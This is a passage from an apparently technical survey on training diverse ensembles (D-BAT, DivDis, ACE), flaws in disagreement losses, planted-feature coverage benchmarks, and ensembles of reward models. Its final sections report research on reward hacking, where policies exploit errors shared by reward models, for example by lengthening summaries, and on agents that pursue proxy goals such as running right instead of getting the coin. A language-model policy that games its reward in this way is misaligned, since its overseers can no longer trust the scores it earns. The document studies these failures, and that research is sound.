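The second network could have got its high scores without learning the correct rule, by recognising which images are unlike the training set and reversing the shortcut on those. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails to produce different features when telling the unlabelled inputs from the training data is easier than learning them. Suppose all the unlabelled photographs of cows and camels came from a different camera than the training photographs. The second network could classify by background for the training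 camera and do the opposite for the other, without using the animal.

### More hypotheses did not help

Benoit and colleagues tested whether training more hypotheses would let the second-best networks catch up with the best. On Waterbirds, the second of D-BAT's networks scored 57.1%, while the third, fourth and fifth scored about 45% each, so adding them did not change the best accuracy. DivDis scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. On the objects, going from two hypotheses to five raised D-BAT's best accuracy from 61.9% to 62.6% and lowered DivDis's from 55.9% to 53.1%.

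DivDis got worse with as many as 64 heads. Benoit and colleagues suspect the cause is averaging the disagreement loss over all pairs of heads. Sixty-four heads form 2,016 pairs, so two identical heads hardly affect the average. They suggest penalising the most similar pair instead.

Choosing the best of many heads is a smaller problem than producing a good one. Lee and colleagues prove that the number of labels on randomly chosen examples needed to identify the best of $N$ heads grows only with the logarithm of $N$. If the best head leads by 30 percentage points, their formula gives 98 labels for two heads and 175 labels for 64 heads, at 95% confidence.

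### ACE replaces the fixed mix rate with a lower limit

ACE, the method of Daniels and colleagues, needs only a lower limit on the mix rate, but its accuracy depends on how close that limit is to the true rate.

Suppose a batch has 64 unlabelled photographs and the mix rate is 10%, so the concepts disagree on about six. With a limit of 50%, ACE selects 32 and so trains the heads to disagree on at least 26 photographs where the correct concepts agree. A limit that is too low leaves useful photographs unused. At a mix rate of 100%, the concepts disagree on all 64, but a limit of 10% trains the heads to disagree on only six.

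This account fits ACE's benchmark results, in which a limit of 10% performed worse as the mix rate rose and a limit of 50% did poorly at low rates. Raising the limit gradually during training reduced but did not eliminate the damage at low mix rates.

Even a correct limit can be too high for a particular batch. If each of the two patterns of disagreement makes up 5% of the unlabelled data, a limit of 10% selects three photographs per pattern from each batch. But by chance, 37% of batches contain fewer than three photographs with a given pattern. This problem doesn't arise in the proof that the correct concepts have zero loss, because the loss there is calculated over the whole dataset.

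One pattern may also be more common than the other. In the unlabelled Waterbirds images, one makes up 40% and the other 10%, so splitting a limit of 50% equally gives the rarer one too large a share. For such datasets, Daniels and colleagues use a variant that selects the most likely disagreements from both patterns together. It did better on the three unbalanced datasets, while separate limits did better on the three balanced ones. The user therefore needs to know roughly how balanced the two patterns are, as well as the mix rate.

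ACE's loss can be written for more than two concepts, but Daniels and colleagues proved and tested its properties only for two. $F$ concepts have $2^F - 2$ patterns of disagreement, so five concepts have 30. If these 30 patterns equally share a limit of 50% of a 64-photograph batch, ACE selects one photograph per pattern. At a limit of 10%, the number per pattern rounds down to zero and the disagreement loss disappears. Selecting from all patterns together would avoid the rounding but could leave most patterns out.

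Daniels and colleagues warn that disagreement may not be enough to learn the intended concept, because heads can fit the labelled data and still disagree based on features unrelated to that concept.

### A low loss without real disagreement

A search for a dissenting model can also fail because of its loss function. Gradient descent cannot maximise the number of disagreements directly, since a small change in the weights usually leaves every label the same. Researchers therefore minimise a smoother loss instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, ask whether the model with the lowest loss also disagrees as much as possible. For a dissenting model $f$ and a reference model $h$, the quantity to maximise is

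$$\alpha \Pr_T[f(x) \neq h(x)] - \Pr_S[f(x) \neq h(x)],$$

where $S$ is the distribution of training inputs, $T$ is that of unlabelled inputs and $\alpha$ is a weight.

If an input has probability $p_S$ in the training data and $p_T$ in the unlabelled data, disagreeing on it raises the objective by $\alpha p_T$ and lowers it by $p_S$. The best model therefore disagrees when $r = p_S/(\alpha p_T)$ is below 1 and agrees when $r$ is above 1.

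Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, use a loss that moves probability away from the reference label and spreads it evenly over the others. They prove that it is a valid disagreement loss on its own. The problem arises when the search combines it with the usual cross-entropy loss on the training inputs. With $K$ labels, the combined loss is lowest when the reference label $y$ and each other label $c$ have the probabilities

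$$p_y = \frac{r}{1+r}, \qquad p_c = \frac{1}{(K-1)(1+r)}.$$

With five labels and $r = 0.5$, the reference label gets 33% of the probability and each of the other four gets 17%. The model still outputs the reference label because it is the most probable one, even though the model should disagree and gives two thirds of the probability to other labels.

Marchant and colleagues prove that a loss from Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) has the same flaw over a narrower range of $r$. For each loss, the table shows the values of $r$ at which the model should disagree but the loss makes it agree.

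| Number of labels | Ginsberg and colleagues | Rosenfeld and Garg |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | none |
| 5 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.63 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.11 to 1 | 0.56 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 to 1 | 0.50 to 1 |

Unlimited data and a more flexible model would not help, because the wrong answer has the lowest possible loss. The flaw does not affect two-label tasks, such as telling cows from camels. It also matters less in a search for functions that fit all the training data, where $\alpha$ is small. Ginsberg and colleagues set $\alpha$ to about $1/N$ for $N$ training examples, so the flaw affects only inputs that are more than $N$ times as probable in the unlabelled data as in training.

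As a fix, Marchant and colleagues propose the disagreement loss

$$-\ln(1 - p_y),$$

which lowers the reference label's probability without spreading the rest evenly. They present a proof that minimising it together with cross-entropy always maximises true disagreement. For more than two labels, however, their own calculation contradicts this. The combined loss depends only on $p_y$, and its minimum is again at $r/(1+r)$. In the example with five labels, the loss is equally low whether the remaining 67% goes to one other label, which makes the model disagree, or gives 17% to each of four, which makes it agree. The new loss therefore allows the greatest disagreement but does not guarantee it. A guarantee would require a different rule for reading the output, such as counting the model as disagreeing whenever the reference label has less than half of the probability.

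In experiments, the new loss still achieved more of the desired disagreement than Rosenfeld and Garg's loss in almost 80% of 130 combinations of image models and changes in the data. Marchant and colleagues also used it to detect harmful changes in heart-disease records with five labels. With samples of ten patients, their test ranked a changed sample above an unchanged one 91% of the time, compared with 82% for Ginsberg and colleagues' loss.

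D-BAT's penalty is not one of the two losses that Marchant and colleagues prove inconsistent. One version of the penalty for several labels equals $-\ln(1 - p_y)$ when the first network is completely confident, so it has the same advantage and the same gap.

### Features that the shared layers discard

In Marchant and colleagues' image experiments, each dissenting model was a linear head on top of the frozen network it was trained to disagree with. A head can use only the information that the frozen layers pass on. Let $\phi(x)$ be the frozen layers' output for a photograph $x$. If $\phi(x) = \phi(x')$, every head must give $x$ and $x'$ the same answer. If the layers keep the background but discard the animal, no head can distinguish a cow on sand from a camel on sand, whatever loss it is trained with.

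Teney and colleagues applied their gradient penalty to classifiers that share a fixed encoder. Pagliardini and colleagues object that if simplicity bias has already made the encoder discard a feature, "it is effectively lost". D-BAT avoids this problem by training complete, separate networks. DivDis's heads share layers, but those layers keep learning, so the disagreement loss can still push them to extract a neglected feature.

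Frozen layers may also weaken a feature without removing it. In Du's experiment with digits and photographs, retraining the last layer recovered only part of the accuracy of a network trained on the photographs alone. A new head on such layers could use the photographs, but probably not as well as a separate network could.

Even when the frozen layers keep several useful features, the heads may all use the same one. Anumasa and colleagues call this "diversity collapse" and attribute it to training every head on the same features and labels with the same loss. Their disagreement loss on blurred images counteracts the collapse but cannot restore information that the frozen layers have discarded. The design is attractive because five heads add only about 4% to the number of parameters. They also attach heads to several frozen networks, which can recover a missing feature only if at least one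 network kept it. The networks may all have discarded the same feature if they all learned from data in which a simpler feature predicts the label.

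## How can coverage be measured with planted features?

In ordinary data, nobody knows all the features that predict the label, so nobody can say what share of them an ensemble has missed. Researchers can measure this share by planting the features themselves. For example, if they plant four features that each predict the training labels perfectly, they can count how many of the four the ensemble uses.

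Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, set out the core of the design. They named it after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a psychological test of how flexibly people change the rule by which they sort cards. With two checks added, the procedure is:

1. Choose $k$ features with $L$ values each, one value per label. Build training images in which all $k$ values match the label, so that only $L$ of the $L^k$ combinations occur.
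2. For each feature, train a separate network on images in which only that feature predicts the label. Its accuracy shows how well this kind of network can learn the feature.
3. Train the ensemble on the matching images, and confirm on held-out images of the same kind that every member fits.
4. Run each member on new images that contain all $L^k$ combinations equally often.
5. Label these images by each feature in turn, and compute each member's accuracy under each labelling.

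Let $v = (v_1, \dots, v_k)$ be a combination of feature values, and let $s_j(v)$ be the share of images with that combination for which member $f$ outputs $v_j$. The member's accuracy for feature $j$ is the average over all combinations:

$$A_j(f) = L^{-k} \sum_{v} s_j(v).$$

Scimeca and colleagues prove that a member that follows one feature alone scores 100% for that feature and exactly $1/L$ for every other.

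Feature coverage is the share of the $k$ features that at least one member follows. Pointwise coverage is the share of unseen combinations on which members disagree, and the remainder is the rate of unanimous answers on ambiguous inputs. The denominator is known here because the single-feature classifiers disagree on every unseen combination, so the region of disagreement includes them all.

### A worked example

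Suppose images have four features, A to D, each either 0 or 1. The training images show two of the 16 combinations, leaving 14 unseen. In an ensemble of five networks, three follow A and two follow B.

| Members | Accuracy for A | For B | For C | For D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4, 5 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Feature coverage is 2 of 4. The members disagree whenever A and B differ, which happens in 8 of the 14 unseen combinations, so pointwise coverage is 57%. They all agree on the other 6, as the formula for missed features predicts.

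If the intended feature is C, the unanimous answer is wrong on 4 of those 6 combinations. Choosing the best member would not help much, because each is right on only 6 of the 14 combinations. Adding more members that follow A or B would not change these numbers. The three-to-two split affects only a majority vote, which always follows A.

### How many models does it take to find four features?

Teney and colleagues built a test of this kind from collages with four features: a digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. There are 51,200 training collages and four test sets of 10,240 each. Some pictures are much harder to classify than others, which makes the raw accuracies hard to compare, so the table rescales the best model's accuracy. On this scale, 0% means guessing and 100% means the accuracy of a network trained on collages in which only that picture predicts the label.

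| Collection | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 models with different seeds | 100% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| 8 models with the gradient penalty | 95% | 81% | 35% | 31% |
| 16 models with the penalty | 94% | 56% | 53% | 45% |
| 32 models with the penalty | 92% | 80% | 70% | 59% |
| 96 models with the penalty | 92% | 87% | 79% | 63% |

If the threshold for counting a feature as found is 50%, the ordinary collection has a feature coverage of 1 in 4. With the penalty, 8 models find two features, 16 find three and 32 find all four. At a threshold of 75%, even 96 models miss the photograph, so an experimenter should fix the threshold before looking at the results. The dip for house numbers at 16 models is probably noise, since that score had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points over five runs. When Lee and colleagues repeated the test with their own code,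 16 models did better on house numbers than 8 did.

The collections need many more models than there are features because a larger share of the models still rely on the digit and the clothing. When Teney and colleagues also tried training the models one after another, each new model differed only slightly from the last, for example by using another pixel of the same digit.

DivDis, Lee and colleagues' method, needed fewer members. Its four heads reached 63% for the house number and 59% for the clothing on the same scale, but only 18% for the photograph. However, unlike the gradient penalty, DivDis also trained on unlabelled collages in which the four pictures varied independently.

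### Boundaries in two dimensions and mixtures in three

Lee and colleagues also trained 20 linear heads on the two-quadrant task. Their plot shows the boundaries spread over all the directions that fit the training data, including the diagonal, which is a rare case of high functional coverage. If the 20 boundaries were evenly spaced over the 90 degrees that fit, every other fitting boundary would be within 2.4 degrees of one of them, and the two classifiers would disagree on only about 2% of the points. But these classifiers differ only in the angle of their boundary, and the number of members needed for such coverage grows very quickly in richer classes of functions.

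*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measures functional coverage in larger sets with puzzles whose solutions a program can list completely, such as finding the causal graphs that fit some observations. Language models propose solutions, and the benchmark scores how many are valid, how many are distinct and what share of the full list they recover. As the lists grow, the proposals can remain valid while the share recovered falls. A high rate of valid answers is therefore not evidence of coverage, and neither is an ensemble's good accuracy.

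Lee and colleagues measured how strongly each model's output correlated with each feature in a three-feature version of the quadrant task. Independently trained models all used a roughly equal mix of the three. DivDis heads, trained in groups of two, three or five, came much closer to using one feature each.

Feature coverage can overstate an ensemble's diversity when its members weight features equally. With three binary features, such a model outputs whichever value at least two of them have. Five of these models would rely on every feature but never disagree. An experimenter should therefore also report pointwise coverage, or count only the features that some member follows by itself.

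### Graded features of a single object

In a collage, each feature has its own part of the image. Scimeca and colleagues (2021) instead used pictures of single objects that vary in colour, scale, shape and orientation, with three labels. They measured each feature's difficulty by the size of the smallest network that could learn it with less than 1% training error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even the largest network they tried, with 273,000 parameters, could not learn orientation to that standard.

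They then trained three very different kinds of network on images in which all four features matched, with ten random initialisations each. All three kinds followed colour almost perfectly. Two scored at chance on the other three features, while the third picked up a little of them. An ensemble mixing the three designs would therefore have covered little more than colour. When Scimeca and colleagues left colour out of the matching features, the networks followed scale instead.

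Orientation shows why the second step of the procedure matters. If no network of the chosen size can fit the labels from orientation alone, no function in the version space relies on it alone, and an ensemble should not be penalized for missing it. The same may be true of the photograph in the collages. Each of Teney and colleagues' models has only about 3,400 weights, so one that used the photograph alone would probably misclassify many of the 51,200 training collages.

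Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) applied the test to ensembles of 100 networks in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*. They trained the networks to disagree on images in which the features varied independently, and assigned each network to the feature for which it scored highest.

| Disagreement loss | Colour | Scale | Shape | Orientation | Accuracy on matching images |
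|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Mutual information, as in DivDis | 86% | 11% | 2% | 1% | 82% |
| Squared distance from the average prediction | 84% | 13% | 1% | 2% | 73% |

By this count, both losses raised feature coverage from 1 of 4 to 4 of 4. But the accuracy in the last column fell, so some members no longer fit the training data and lie outside the version space. If each member trained with the squared distance either fit perfectly or guessed among the three labels, their average accuracy of 73% would mean that about 41% of them guessed. The highest-score rule would spread the guessers evenly over the four features, so about 30% of all members would appear to follow something other than colour. Only 16% did, so poor fit alone could explain that result.

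Average accuracy for the three neglected features rose by 3 to 8 percentage points, depending on the loss, which is evidence against that explanation because guessing would not produce such a rise. Recounting without the members that fail on the matching images would settle the question. That check would matter even more for an earlier version of the experiment, in *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023). There, one loss moved 32% of the members away from colour, but average accuracy on matching images fell to 58%.

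### Matching members to features

An experimenter needs test images labelled by a feature to find out whether any ensemble member follows it. This is a fair way to measure coverage, but it overstates what a user without such labels would achieve. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes this point about a later version of the collages, in which experimenters pick the best model separately for each test set. It suggests that this selection may be justified because users often have a few labelled examples from the new conditions.

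Picking the best of many members also inflates scores by chance. If 32 members guess independently on 100 test images, the best will typically score about 60%. With 10,240 images, as in the collages, it will score about 51%. The simplest control is to match members to features on half of the test images and score them on the other half. Applying the same matching to an ordinary ensemble of equal size shows how much of a score comes from selection.

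Teney and colleagues ran a stricter check on a dataset of objects in several visual styles. They picked the model that did best on paintings from the diverse collection and from an ordinary one, then used each, without retraining, to detect horses and people in a different dataset. The model from the diverse collection ranked an image with the target above one without it 79.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the model from the ordinary collection. So the advantage extended beyond the paintings used to select the models.

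In their tests of ACE, Daniels and colleagues instead match each head to a different concept and average the two accuracies. This average can be high even when both heads learn the same concept. If the concepts disagree on 10% of the test images, two identical background classifiers score 100% for the background and 90% for the animal, or 95% on average. Daniels and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the gain over standard training. Another solution is to score only the images on which the concepts disagree, where the identical pair would average 50%.

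### Members that mix features

One-to-one pairing also prevents a single member from counting as the best for several features. In their collage results, Lee and colleagues report the best head for each picture separately, so one head can count more than once. With two heads, the best scores were 98.1% for the digit, 66.5% for the house number and 62.5% for the clothing. A head that matches the digit that closely can match the house number or the clothing only about 52% of the time, so both other scores must come from the second head. That head either mixed the two features or, if the scores are averages over several runs, used different ones in different runs.

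An experimenter can distinguish these cases by reporting each chosen member's accuracy on every feature, as Teney and colleagues did for their sets of 32. The best model for house numbers scored 79.3% on them, 51.0% on digits and 51.4% on photographs, so it had specialised. Teney and colleagues warn that members may mix robust and spurious features if the collection has too few models, and that a robust solution may be split between several members if it has too many.

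A member's accuracy on each feature does not show how it combines them. A member scores 75% for each of A and B if it outputs 1 only when both are 1, if it outputs 1 when at least one is 1, or if it follows A on half of the images and B on the rest. Listing its output for each of the 16 combinations of feature values distinguishes these three cases.

### Are planted features too easy to separate?

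The gradient penalty pushes models to respond to different pixels, and collages make this easy because each feature occupies its own pixels. Teney and colleagues also published a version of the collages that shuffles the positions of the pictures, but used the fixed order in their own tests. They rejected an even simpler benchmark of coloured digits because it stores the colours in separate input channels, so a network receives the features already separated.

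Features that share pixels are a harder test, and natural features with known labels are harder still. In the 2023 study of 100-member ensembles, Scimeca and colleagues also used photographs of faces labeled for traits such as age, gender and ethnicity. In one dataset, the DivDis loss led only 6% of the members to use a feature other than ethnicity. In another, all 100 still relied on pale skin. A method's score on collages may therefore be a poor guide to how it would do on photographs.

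Planting a feature in natural images is a compromise between the two. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) lays textures over CIFAR-10 photographs and varies how reliably the textures predict the label. Networks tended to rely on the texture if it was highly predictive early in training, and making it less clear often did not reduce this reliance as long as it still predicted the label. Networks relied on the texture less when it was unreliable at first, but further training on images with a reliable texture quickly removed this benefit. Coverage can therefore depend on the order of the training data, so a comparison between methods should keep that order the same.

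### Features that nobody planted

An ensemble can find every planted feature and still miss one that the experimenter does not know about. In 2021, Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on face photographs in which age, gender and ethnicity all matched the label. The networks classified new faces with the same match almost perfectly, but none of the three traits was enough to explain this accuracy. The researchers suspect that the networks also used a fourth, unlabelled feature.

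Unplanned features also turn up in standard benchmarks. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) examined pictures of birds in which the background was the known spurious feature. Landbirds outnumbered waterbirds, and this imbalance became "another shortcut". Using the same number of examples for each label removes this problem, and varying everything else at random, as Scimeca and colleagues did with the simple objects, removes many others.

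The planted design can also reveal unplanned features. If a member uses only the planted features, it must give the same answer for all images with the same planted values. An experimenter can group the test images by these values and check whether the answers vary within a group. They may vary because the member detects a planted feature imperfectly, but if they follow some other property of the images, the member is using an unplanned feature.

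A blind test can show whether a method finds features that its developers did not have in mind. One team plants six features but reveals only four to the developers, who tune their method on those. The team then scores the ensemble on the two hidden features, which the developers could not tune for. The team still had to think of the hidden features, so even a perfect score gives no estimate of how many features the ensemble would miss in natural data.

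## Do ensembles of reward models and language models represent alternative goals?

Training can leave a goal ambiguous, just as it can leave a label ambiguous. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a proxy goal as one that leads to behaviour similar to the true goal's in most training situations but very different in some new ones. An agent that has learned a proxy goal can be just as skilled in the new situations but pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

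*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provides the standard example, using a modified version of the platform game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the coin appeared in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the right end. Agents trained from different random seeds behaved the same way, so an ensemble of them would probably not include one that goes for the coin.

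### Disagreement without the coin

CoinRun has the same structure as the cows and camels example. Suppose the reward depends only on whether the agent touches the coin and whether it is at the right end. The training data determine the reward for two of the four combinations, both and neither, so four reward functions fit. One rewards touching the coin, one being at the right end, one either, and one only both together.

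The agents had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no noticeable difference to it. They then made it possible to pass through the wall at the end. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, but neither represented the coin.

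The agent's internal features may not represent the coin either. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a second network on levels with randomly placed coins to decide when an expert should take over from the agent. When this network received the raw images, it called the expert 11.4% of the time with a coin present and never without one. When it received the agent's internal features instead, it called the expert less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%). The researchers conclude that the features do not capture the coin. The result only suggests this, because the second network tended to call the expert near ledges, where the coin often lay, and may not have needed to detect the coin. If they are right, no set of reward heads on those features could represent "get the coin".

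Agents can learn to pursue the coin when the training data separate the two goals. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to collect coins placed anywhere.

### Two reward functions from ACE

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) left the training levels of *CoinRun* fully ambiguous and used ACE to learn two reward functions. ACE trains predictors to disagree on selected unlabelled inputs. The algorithm was proprietary at the time, so other researchers could not reproduce the result from the paper alone. Daniels and colleagues described the method publicly in 2025.

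ACE learned which situations in the training levels earned a reward. The agent then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward. It moved mostly right and saved the images from the first 50 time steps. From these images, ACE produced two reward functions, one matching "go right" and the other "get the coin". A "prudent" agent maximised their average. For another agent, a person looked at one high-scoring image for each function and picked the correct function, which the agent then used as its reward while training on the new levels. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels.

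| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both reward functions | 65.4% |
| ACE, reward function chosen by a person | 71.7% |

An agent that ignores the coin still gets it in more than half of the levels, because the coin often lies in its path. The standard agent's small lead over random moves may come entirely from avoiding monsters and obstacles.

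The person's choice between two images can rule out more functions than a single label. Suppose one image shows the agent at a coin in the middle of a level, and the other shows it at the right end without a coin. If each situation earns either a full reward or none, preferring the first image means that only the first situation earns the reward. Of the four reward functions, only "get the coin" fits, whereas labelling the cow in the desert left two functions.

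The experiment shows that a pair of learned reward functions can include both goals. Armstrong and colleagues did not train an ordinary ensemble of reward functions for comparison, so we don't know which goals one would include. ACE also used images from levels where the coin was not at the right end, which the standard agent never saw. With the chosen reward function, the agent still failed to get the coin in 28% of levels, and the score does not show whether the reward function or the agent's lack of skill caused these failures.

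### Reward models with the same blind spots

Language models usually get their reward from a reward model, a network trained on pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer. Developers use it to pick the best of several responses, or to train the policy, the language model that writes them. A policy trained to score highly tends to produce responses that the reward model overrates. This is called reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models can prevent it only if some members score those responses low.

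In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how much variety such ensembles need. They pretrained the language model T5 five times from different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on human preferences, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models in each set of 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data. For example, the largest models for judging summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. With labels this noisy, the models resemble members of a Rashomon set more than members of a version space. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about which of 16 responses was best more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run were more likely to overrate each other's top choices than models from different runs were.

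| Reward used to choose summaries | Share that beat the original policy's summary |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

The judge in this table was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may share some of the ensembles' errors. For summaries, a second judge, a separate language model, also favoured the ensemble whose members came from different pretraining runs. When the ensembles were used to choose the best of several dialogue responses, its ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds.

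Even in the more varied ensemble, members shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy to maximise the ensemble's average score, summaries became twice as long, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than those they rejected. Policies trained on single members also wrote much longer summaries. In dialogue, the share of answers containing lists rose to about half. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists, so a reward model that ignored lists would probably have fitted the data about as well. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, whichever member supplied the reward.

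Adding more members cannot correct an error that they share on average. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove this for policies that maximise reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. If $n$ reward models come independently from one training process, their average approaches a fixed function $\bar r$ as $n$ grows. The gap in quality between the resulting policy and one trained on $\bar r$ itself shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If $\bar r$ overrates long summaries, an ensemble of any size will, on average, overrate them too. Similarly, Dern and colleagues' infinite ensemble made the same predictions as one infinitely wide network.

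The members' scores cannot reveal a shared error either, as Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove. Let judge $j$ give a response the score $r_j = q + e_j$, where $q$ is its true quality and $e_j$ is the judge's error. For any amount $h$,

$$r_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h).$$

If every judge gives long summaries an extra point, the judges' scores and the amount they disagree are the same as if they were accurate and long summaries really were one point better. Telling these two cases apart requires outside evidence about quality.

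Afrin and Shihab also calculate how many independent judges an ensemble is worth. If $J$ judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is as accurate as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In one of their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

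In another test, five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Choosing by their average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, and a wrong answer for another 27% where a correct one was available. Ensembles of five did 2.8 percentage points better than single judges.

Mixing model families does not necessarily remove shared errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on maths problems with the average judgment of four models from different families as the reward. Accuracy improved at first but fell with longer training, while the ensemble's reward kept rising. One of the four judges was the model being trained, which may have made the reward easier to exploit.

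Some ensembles have far less variety than this. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) puts ten reward heads on one frozen Gemma-2B model, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total. This saves a lot of storage, but no head can recover information that the frozen layers discard.

### Choosing among heads with a few examples

Preference data can also be ambiguous because people want different things. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, train an ensemble on pooled preferences, then use a few examples from a particular user or task to decide which members to trust. Their method, HyRe, attaches many heads to one pretrained model and trains them all on the same data. Each head's output includes that of a fixed random network, which helps to keep the heads from becoming identical. If head $k$ gets $m_k$ of the new examples wrong,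 its weight is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-m_k}}{\sum_i e^{-m_i}}.$$

A head with three fewer mistakes than another counts about 20 times as much. Reweighting does not change the network, so it can only blend functions that the heads already represent. Any gain is evidence that some heads suit the new task better than others.

Lee, Williams and colleagues tested this on RewardBench, a collection of 27 preference datasets, with two different base models.

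| Version | Gemma-2B base | Gemma2-2B base |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 84.5% | 88.4% |
| Heads weighted equally | 84.5% | 87.1% |
| HyRe, five labels per dataset | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| HyRe, ten labels per dataset | 87.2% | 89.7% |
| Best head, chosen with the test labels | 90.0% | 93.1% |

Using ten labels raised accuracy by more than 2.5 points over equal weights, so the heads differ in useful ways. The last row probably overstates how useful these differences are, because picking the best of many heads with the test labels inflates the score by chance.

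A test with two conflicting goals gives a better idea of the range of alternatives. With its heads weighted equally, the ensemble agreed with 66.3% of people's judgments about which response was more helpful and 50.9% of their judgments about which was more harmless. Reweighting the heads raised these figures to at most 68.4% and 57.7%. (The paper's labels for the two reweighted versions appear to be switched.) Models fine-tuned for one goal reached 73.0% on helpfulness or 73.3% on harmlessness, and about 32% on the other goal. The heads therefore covered only a small part of the range between the two goals. The fine-tuned models learned from much more data about their goal and may no longer fit the original preferences, so some of the range that the heads missed may lie outside the ensemble's Rashomon set.

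Lee, Williams and colleagues also ran a synthetic test much like the example of five features that always agree. Every training point had five inputs, all positive for one label and all negative for the other. Test points had any mixture of signs, and a random linear boundary determined their labels. HyRe was more accurate than fine-tuning when there were only a few new labels, but fine-tuning overtook it with more labels because fine-tuning was not limited to blends of the existing heads. The same happened on images of tumours from a new hospital. On four other datasets, reweighting did no better than equal weights. The researchers suggest that the training data left little ambiguity in those tasks, but the result would look the same if none of the heads represented the right alternative.

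Pooling people's preferences can hide the alternatives. If 60% of people prefer short answers, a reward model gets the lowest loss by giving the short answer a 60% chance of being preferred, which describes neither group. Young's eight networks similarly converged on an average of two possibilities. In a synthetic test with conflicting labellers, however, HyRe's heads learned distinct, sharp boundaries. Their sharpness depended on a setting of the fixed random networks, so the training procedure partly determines which preferences the ensemble represents.

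### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Language models from different companies differ in pretraining data, architecture and fine-tuning. Since they have not all learned from the same data, an ensemble of them does not belong to a single version space. Studies of such models mostly compare wrong answers rather than goals, but they show how much variety comes from combining models that differ in these ways.

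*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they had neither in common. Replacing the weaker members of an ensemble with better ones may therefore make its members' remaining errors more alike. The comparison with random picks doesn't account for questions with an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, which could explain some of the agreement.

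*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. By Afrin and Shihab's formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other research, and because a surprising event makes all reasonable forecasters wrong in the same direction.

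Selecting models for diversity helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. To compare two answers $x$ and $y$, they measured how much better the texts compress together than separately:

$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}},$$

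where $C$ is the compressed length. If the answers compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 150 together, the distance is 0.42. Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation with the bytes of each answer in random order and removed the part of the distance that this predicted. What remains reflects how the models order and structure their text, rather than its length or its mix of characters.

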